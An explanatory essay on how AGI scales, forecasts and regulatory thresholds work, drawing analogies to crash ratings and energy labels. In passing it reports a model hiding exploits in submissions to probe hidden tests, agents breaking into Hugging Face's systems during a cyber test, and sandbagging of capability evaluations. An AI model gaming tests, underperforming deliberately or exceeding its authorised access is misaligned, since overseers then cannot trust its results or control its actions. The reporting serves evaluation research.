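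DeepMind's scale of autonomy, from tool to agent, is more like J3016 than its performance levels are, despite their similar numbering, because it too describes how people and machines divide the work. The performance levels compare measured ability with percentiles of skilled adults, so a higher level means a better system, unlike in J3016. A manufacturer can decide who is supposed to take over when a car gets into difficulty, but a developer can't make its model a "Competent AGI" by designing it as one, because the model's measured ability has to match the median skilled adult's.

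SAE's insistence on stating the conditions under which a car can drive itself applies more directly to AI. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is incomplete unless the report specifies the harness, just as "Level 4" is incomplete without the roads and weather in which the car can drive.

### Stars that depend on the weakest area

Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests new cars, awards up to five stars to help buyers compare models and to encourage manufacturers to do more than the law requires. It has given each car one overall rating since 2009 (Euro NCAP, *Assessment Protocol*, 2021). Under the scheme used until 2025, a car needed minimum scores in all four areas to get five stars, so a strong result in one could not fully make up for a weak result in another (The Car Expert, *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*).

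The scheme that began in 2026 keeps this principle but changes the areas, which now follow the stages of a crash, from the technology that supports safe driving to the rescue afterwards. Each area is worth 100 points. Euro NCAP's *Protocol Overall Assessment* (2026) requires at least 80 points in every area for five stars, 70 for four, 60 for three, 50 for two and 40 for one.

Suppose a car gets these results:

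| Area | Points | Highest rating these points allow |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 85 | 5 stars |
| Crash Avoidance | 92 | 5 stars |
| Crash Protection | 90 | 5 stars |
| Post-Crash | 65 | 3 stars |

The Post-Crash result consists of all 40 points for rescue information, 5 of the 25 for intervention after a crash and 20 of the 35 for freeing the occupants. The car's average is 83 points, but it gets three stars because Post-Crash is its weakest area. An advanced emergency-call system that earned the 20 missing intervention points would raise Post-Crash to 85 points and the car to five stars. Raising Crash Avoidance from 92 to 100 would not add a star. The example uses the standard thresholds and leaves out a "soft landing" rule that applies only in 2026 and 2027.

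Within each area, strengths can still offset weaknesses. Crash Protection has 40 points for frontal impacts, 35 for side impacts, 5 for rear impacts and 20 for protecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A car with full marks for all three types of impact and none for protecting vulnerable road users would have 80 points, just enough for five stars. Euro NCAP prevents some results like this with "backstops", which limit the overall rating even when a car has enough points for a higher one. For example, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a score of zero for a critical body region rules out a fifth star.

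Euro NCAP also calculates an average when it rates vans and other commercial vehicles, but uses it only for the annual Best in Class ranking. The *CV Protocol Overall Assessment* gives each area a weight in that average, but bases the stars on minimum scores, as Euro NCAP does for cars. The designers of an AGI scale could likewise rank systems by an average without using it to decide whether a system counts as AGI.

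### Five stars in 2005, none in 2017

Euro NCAP keeps its protocols unchanged for three years at a time, then usually raises the requirements. Under its *Protocol Application of Star Rating* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which the car earned it and for two more periods. A car therefore keeps its stars for six to nine years, depending on when it was tested.

The Fiat Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2005. Fiat was still selling it in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it no stars. The car scored about 50% for protecting adults and pedestrians, but it scored zero for safety technology, and missing the minimum in that area was enough to reduce its overall rating to zero. The Punto was no more dangerous than before, but Euro NCAP had raised its criteria as other cars became safer.

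Car rating schemes that raise their criteria as cars improve help buyers see which new cars are good by current standards. But average star ratings could then stay flat for twenty years while cars improved enormously. The Artificial Analysis index has the same weakness as a record of progress. If the criteria for AGI also rose whenever AI improved, developers might never meet them, however capable their systems became.

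Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) checked Euro NCAP's star ratings against Swedish accident records in *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data*. They found that the risk of a fatal injury was about 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Deaths were rare, so this estimate is very uncertain, but the risk of serious injury was also lower. Car safety ratings can be compared with deaths and injuries, but general intelligence could show up in almost any kind of work, so it is much less clear what outcome an AGI scale should predict.

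Crash tests also show that manufacturers may design for a test when they know exactly what it will measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States introduced a test in which only the outer edge of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. In 2016, it tried the same crash on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one earned a good rating. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened the side they expected the institute to test. AI developers can similarly train for a known benchmark, and a small change to the tasks can reveal that they have done so.

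### Making room at the top of the energy label

The European Union's energy label rates household appliances in efficiency classes, coloured from green for the most efficient to red for the least. A fridge's class depends on its annual electricity use as a percentage of a reference value for a fridge of that type and size. The EU introduced the label in the 1990s, with classes from A to G, so that buyers could compare efficiency and manufacturers would have a reason to improve it.

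Fridges improved so much that class A on the EU energy label filled up. The EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above it rather than making A harder to reach. This spared manufacturers from having existing products downgraded, but it made the label misleading. From July 2012, most new fridges had to reach at least A+ to enter the market. The label still showed classes down to D, so an A+ fridge looked excellent even though it was in the lowest class the rules still allowed.

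The extra classes may also have weakened the label's effect on buyers. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, asked German consumers to choose between televisions with different labels. Energy efficiency influenced their choices less, and price more, when the label included the new classes than when it ran from A to G.

An EU regulation of 2017 abolished the plus classes, and rescaled energy labels for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions reached shops in March 2021. A fridge now gets an A only if it uses at most 41% of the reference amount of electricity. The regulation requires the European Commission to set class A so that no products are expected to qualify at first and most models are unlikely to qualify for at least ten years. If the Commission expects further improvement, it must also review the label when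 it finds that 30% of products sold are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B together.

The old label was saturated, like a benchmark on which every leading model scores above 95%. Benchmark designers also try to leave room at the top of the scale, but they currently can't leave enough to last ten years. In one harness, Astra came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 within months of the test's release.

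Rescaling did less harm to the energy label than it does to an AI index, because the label also states consumption in kilowatt-hours. A fridge that went from A+++ to C did not use more electricity. The EU changed the test conditions for fridges at the same time, so the figures on old and new labels are not exactly comparable, but anyone can measure an old fridge and a new one with the same meter. When Astra fell from 61 to 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, there was no physical quantity to show that the model had stayed the same.

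The energy label also has no fixed endpoint. Class A marks what the best appliances might achieve in the coming years, so it makes sense to raise the standard once they achieve it. An AGI threshold refers to human abilities, which do not change when AI systems reach top scores on a benchmark. If designers replace that benchmark with a harder one and keep the same pass mark, they raise the threshold, and a system that matched people on the old test could fall short on the new one. To keep the threshold the same, they would have to test people on the new benchmark too and base the pass mark on people's scores.

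## How forecasters turn a scale into a date

A fixed AGI threshold lets forecasters estimate when a system will reach it. They usually choose a scale, fit a trend to past results, decide what value counts as AGI, and extend the trend to that value with some allowance for error. Few scales provide everything needed to do this.

| Scale | Past results for a trend | Value that counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|
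| AGI Score | Two models | 100% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many models since 2023 | None |
| DeepMind's levels | A few approximate ratings from 2023 | Disputed, though Level 2 fits many definitions |
| DeepMind's ability profile | No complete profiles | None |
| METR's time horizon | Models since 2019 | None |

A forecaster who uses levels must also estimate how long each step will take, which is difficult even with NASA's readiness levels.

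### Two dates from the same ratings

The choice of scale can move the date by years even when the underlying results stay the same. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, about 2.4 years later. Extending a straight line through their scores gives these dates:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points a year | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | 27% | 57% | 12.5 | Around the start of 2029 |
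| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% | 7 | 2036 |
| Long-term memory storage alone | 0% | 0% | 0 | Never |

Two points are too few for a forecast because a line fits any two points perfectly, so they can't show whether progress is steady or how much results scatter around the trend. The example isolates only the effect of the aggregation rule, since Fourati used the domain ratings that Hendrycks and colleagues published and combined them differently.

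Both measures reach 100% only when a system has full marks in all ten domains, so they must get there on the same day. The two lines reach 100% seven years apart, so at least one of them is wrong. Fourati's date also depends on the floor that replaces zeros in his formula. With a floor of 0.1 instead of 0.000001, GPT-4 scores about 24% and GPT-5 about 48%, and his line reaches 100% in 2030.

Long-term memory retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models either. If each domain of the AGI Score follows its own straight line and stops at full marks, the other seven reach full marks by late 2032, but the total never rises above 77%. The line for the total reaches 100% in 2029 only because it implicitly counts further gains in mathematics and reading, which already have full marks.

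Small grading errors also change the date. If a stricter grader had scored GPT-5 at 54% and a more generous one had scored GPT-4 at 30%, the date would be early 2030. With errors of the same size in the other direction, it would be spring 2028.

### A scale measured in working time

METR's time horizon avoids the problem of combining abilities because it measures only the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

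To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful completion times as each task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the length doubles. Its odds are 4 to 1 on 30-minute tasks, which is an 80% chance of success, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

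The average doesn't show how much a model's results vary between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Hours are a real unit, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour one, but a model with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of one with a two-hour horizon. METR fits an exponential trend, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, because it matched the measurements from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did.

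Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon has risen from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is therefore among the last within the task set's range, and even that is very uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the newest models still failed relatively few tasks, which makes it difficult to tell where a model's success rate falls to 50%.

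Small decisions in the analysis make a large difference. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Older models were affected less, so the correction changed the trend as well as the latest value. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts to cheat. METR (2026) reports that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Counting such a run as a success rewards the model for finding a fault in the test, but a model marked as failing might have been able to do the task without cheating.

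METR's new analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

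### Which tasks, and for whom?

METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The people who set the completion times had little background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for someone who knows the project well.

METR (2026) notes that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the software and computer-use horizons both doubled every four months, the computer-use horizon would reach any given length about two years after the software one. An AGI needs to handle both kinds of task, so a forecast based on software tasks alone may be too early.

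Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR's sample of people is small and biased. The sampling problem would do limited damage to a forecast if it affected all tasks equally. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and a date forecast from a fixed threshold in hours would be off by only one doubling time. A bias that grew with task length would be worse because it would distort the measured rate of progress.

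Results on the new open-ended tasks are evidence for Witkin's first complaint. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Estimates from inside companies support the same conclusion. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's own data, in which the 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for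 software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon is hours or days. Both can be right because they measure different work at different levels of reliability.

### Choosing the horizon that counts as AGI

Even with a perfect measurement of the horizon, forecasters would still have to choose a threshold. One might choose a month, because people can divide most larger projects into month-long pieces, while another might choose several years, because a scientist can spend that long on a problem before knowing whether the approach works.

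Suppose a model had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. Reaching a threshold of a given number of hours would take log2(threshold/40) doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as 40 hours, so reaching it would take about 5.6 doublings. The table compares METR's recent doubling time with its older estimate of about seven months.

| Threshold | Doublings | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
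|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Three years | 7.2 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| Ten years | 9.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

*METR Time Horizons* finds that the horizon recently grew tenfold each year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Raising the threshold from a month to ten years delays the date by about two years on the faster trend and four on the slower. Disagreements about the threshold therefore matter less when growth is fast, but only if the trend continues. The paper's author expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error, takes up a large share of computing budgets, but still gives a median estimate of three years to AGI.

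Other forecasters expect each doubling to be faster than the last. If the first took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take 3.6/(1 - 0.9), or 36 months, and the horizon would exceed any threshold by late 2029. In such a model, the date can depend more on the assumed speed-up than on any measurement.

### The AI Futures Project's three methods

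The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replaces the general term AGI with named milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI |
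| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In its charts, the group uses "AGI" to mean the last of these. The first two are thresholds for particular jobs, and a system could reach them and still do poorly at others, such as social work.

The group's original model used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought an 80% horizon of one year would be enough, instead of three years. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

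By August, the AI Futures Project considered it unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other methods. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The group extrapolates the uplift above 1, so that an uplift of 1 (no benefit) counts as zero. In its simplest version, the wait is

months = T × log2((U - 1) / (u - 1))

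where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder and T is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and 5. The uplift above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |
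| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 months |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 44 months |

In this example, today's uplift matters most and the threshold matters least. The group gives the uplift method the most weight because it thinks the uplift an Automated Coder needs is clearer than the corresponding horizon or revenue, and because uplift above 1 seems to follow an exponential trend more closely than the time horizon does. The evidence about today's uplift is poor. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who valued AI were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. An earlier survey gave 1.25, but it covered only the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and reported a median rather than a geometric mean, so the rise partly reflects changes in the survey.

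One reader of the August update objected that an AI that makes programmers 20 times faster may still be useless without them. The reader wanted evidence that AI can work independently. The group's full model simulates which coding tasks AI can take over, but its simple extrapolation assumes that a large enough speed-up implies independence.

The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, then extends this relationship to that figure. Revenue shows that customers find a system useful, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

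The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people guessed the parameters for all three. The group says its members did their best not to look at the results before guessing, though one member, Eli Lifland, had seen the simple uplift model's results.

The model makes its assumptions explicit, but the members then adjust its output by judgement. Brendan Halstead cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought the estimate was too confident. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed part of an earlier disagreement with Kokotajlo to a "pure vibes-level difference" in how fast coding agents seemed likely to improve.

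### A change of three years in three months

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been around 2030.

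The main reason was METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic. Its central result, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was that progress on Anthropic's private version of the Epoch index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29 after October 2025, a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was now responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

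The estimate depends heavily on both numbers. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR found a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. With 1.1 and the same 80%, AI would have sped up progress by only 8%. Most of the tests also had clear goals and checkable results, and models do best on that kind of task. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting acceleration. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading, but outsiders cannot check those models.

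In dating milestones since August, the group has also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of when the milestones will actually happen would give later dates, because it would have to allow for pauses and regulation.

### The questions behind the medians

Forecasting platforms and expert panels ask people for a date without using an explicit model, but they still have to specify a threshold. The "weakly general AI" question on the platform Metaculus requires a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Requiring a single system excludes a collection of specialised programs, but the tests cover a small part of what people do with their minds.

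On Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave this milestone a median date of August 2028. About 1,900 gave a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI much more strictly, as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

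A forecaster's median date for AGI is earlier if it assumes that AGI will arrive before some deadline. Someone might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then only 40%, so the headline "AGI by 2050" makes them sound more confident than they are.

Forecasters can't use the AGI Score to answer this occupational question either. Hendrycks and colleagues state that it does not directly predict automation, so a trend line in the score that reaches 100% in 2029 does not contradict a median forecast of 2050.

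### How much definitions explain

The two Metaculus questions use different definitions but share a platform and probably many forecasters, so the gap of about four years between their medians is some evidence of the effect of definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups had the same definition, and their medians differ by three years.

*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026) argues that most disputes about dates are really about definitions. It points out that medians in expert surveys move by more than seventy years when the question changes from tasks to occupations. The best-known example comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation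 better and more cheaply.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that had reached the first milestone would also have reached the second. The 69-year gap therefore shows how much wording can change people's answers, even when the two milestones are nearly the same, and not that occupations would take 69 years longer to automate.

Definitions also cannot explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI Futures Project's milestone, matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is at least as hard as the institute's, outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, yet the AI Futures Project gives an earlier date. Some of the difference comes from timing, because the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Some comes from the condition that nobody slows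 development. The rest probably reflects different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

Forecasters' beliefs about how fast AI will progress determine how much the choice of definition matters. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to speed up AI development so much that the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI might take only months. Someone who expects steady progress could put the same two milestones decades apart. Even forecasters who agree on a milestone can disagree about its date. Mowshowitz uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher and has read the same METR report, but he puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 below 50%.

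## How companies and governments use scores and levels

A law, safety policy or contract that uses a threshold has to set out in advance what to measure, who decides whether a system has crossed it, and what happens then, whereas a forecaster can revise one in the next update. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computing that went into training a model as its starting point. OpenAI's safety policy is based on what a model can do in particular dangerous fields. In OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, large sums depended on reaching general intelligence until the two companies rewrote the contract in April 2026.

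### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition doesn't refer to AGI or human performance.

The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is hard to apply, so the Act adds a threshold for training computation. Under the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The company must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

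*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate how much computation is used to train a model. The first multiplies the speed of the hardware by the time it runs. If a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their top speed, they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second in total and pass the threshold of 10^25 operations after 29 days. The second uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

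In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the use of training compute in regulation as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can check it. A benchmark score isn't available until there is a model to test. In a later paper with the same main title, Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, add that a cloud provider might confirm the compute figure without seeing a company's secrets. They also argue that because large amounts of compute are expensive, the rule falls mainly on developers who can afford to comply.

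The correlation between training compute and capability has weakened, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Models such as OpenAI's o1 give better answers when they reason for longer, which uses compute after training. Developers also train models on text that other models have written, which makes it harder to decide which compute to count. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

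Because of that last trend, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced, even though the legal definition moves with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Commission can change the number without a new law. An internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the July text still has 10^25.

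CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, makes the more basic objection that one-dimensional thresholds like the EU AI Act's compute threshold depart significantly from the Act's original approach. The Act originally regulated AI systems according to their use, whatever the technology behind them, and lawmakers added the compute threshold after ChatGPT appeared.

California and New York set a higher compute threshold than the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but applies its fuller duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature also used 10^26 in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations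 would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not the one in either state.

### Exceptions in both directions

A company whose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train can contest the presumption of systemic risk. It has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's summary of the Commission's 2025 guidelines. This might help a developer whose long training run produced a mediocre model. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission rejects arguments that lack sufficient evidence, and the model remains classified as a systemic risk.

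The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*), as well as benchmark results and how widely people use the model. A small model could therefore have the same duties as a large one.

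Capability is formally the deciding criterion and compute only a default, but the default probably decides most cases in practice, because it is the only criterion a company can apply to itself without guessing what the Commission will think. Article 51 mentions "indicators and benchmarks" but sets no required score for any of them, and the internal note postponed further work on the criteria for systemic risk.

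### A composite score for regulators

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest how a benchmark score could fill that gap. Their paper is another outside study for the Commission's research service and does not represent Commission policy. They use principal component analysis to extract the main component from a table of models and benchmark results, and treat that component as a measure of general capability. To score a model on four benchmarks, they multiply each result, as a fraction from 0 to 1, by that benchmark's weight, add the products and subtract 5.25.

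The regulator would then choose a reference model on the borderline of the class and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

To spare developers of weak models the cost of testing, they propose doing the tests in steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is out of the class immediately, and so is one that then falls below 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH. They stress that the percentages are only illustrative. Two invented models show what the combination of a sum and early exits can do:

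| Test | Weight in the sum | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 2.60 | 85% | 64% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.27 | 75% | 90% |
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 2.30 | 90% | 95% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1.98 | 0% | 95% |
| Score after subtracting 5.25 | | 1.48 | 3.42 |
| In the class? | | Yes | No |

K cannot write a working program but still counts as highly capable, because high scores on other tests make up for it. L would score much higher than K, but nobody would calculate its score because it misses the MMLU-Pro cut-off by one point. Real models are rarely as lopsided as K, and L's results would look suspicious. But a regulator that wanted to catch models like L could base the exit on more than one test.

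Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and letting the regulator lower a benchmark's assumed maximum if some of its answers are wrong. They thought it plausible that leading models had already saturated HumanEval by May 2025. Their fuller basket includes 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark in which OpenAI later found tests that rejected correct solutions.

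Raising the threshold would remove some models from the class even though they hadn't changed. This fits the Act's definition, since a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 no longer is. It works less well for managing danger, because a model that could help someone commit a crime last year can still do so after better models arrive.

### Reasons to score badly

AI companies normally want high scores, so they may train for the test or choose a test harness that raises their results. But if a high score brings legal duties, a company near the threshold has a reason to score lower. For example, if the cut-off were 65%, a developer whose model would get 66% could avoid every duty in the class by scoring two points lower.

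Developers could lower a model's score by training it to fail certain questions, or by testing it carelessly, with poor prompts or few tools. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch offenders. They would also specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the method the company claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count.

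They also expect reputation to help, because customers will take a low score to mean a poor model. This argument is reasonable for the benchmarks in their basket, because companies advertise those scores. It fails for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since no legitimate customer wants a high score. It is also weaker for tests with many steps and tools, where two honest teams can get quite different scores from the same model. For example, Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same foundation on the same day.

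Compute leaves less room for this kind of manipulation. A company can stop training just below 10^25 operations, but its model then gets less training, which is a real disadvantage. To hide a larger run, the company would have to misreport how it used thousands of chips, and its cloud provider might know. It is less certain what should count toward the total, such as computation spent on producing training data or on an older model that the new one learned from.

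### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets separate High and Critical thresholds for each field it tracks and ties safeguards to them. On 1 September 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

A model meets that threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

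OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra scored 100%. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs web pages' programs in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

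These results are alarming, but they don't match the definition exactly. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the experts' published results concern a browser and an operating system. It also requires that there be no human intervention, whereas OpenAI says Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser standard. No test score leads automatically to the label, so OpenAI's staff weighed the evidence and concluded that it was enough. Their caution makes sense, because wrongly withholding the label could do far more harm than wrongly applying it.

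OpenAI also applied the label in stages. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level after expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. A policy with thresholds is useful here because it lets a developer begin to act when it can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, without waiting for proof that the model is above it.

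A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The rating was only one reason OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August.

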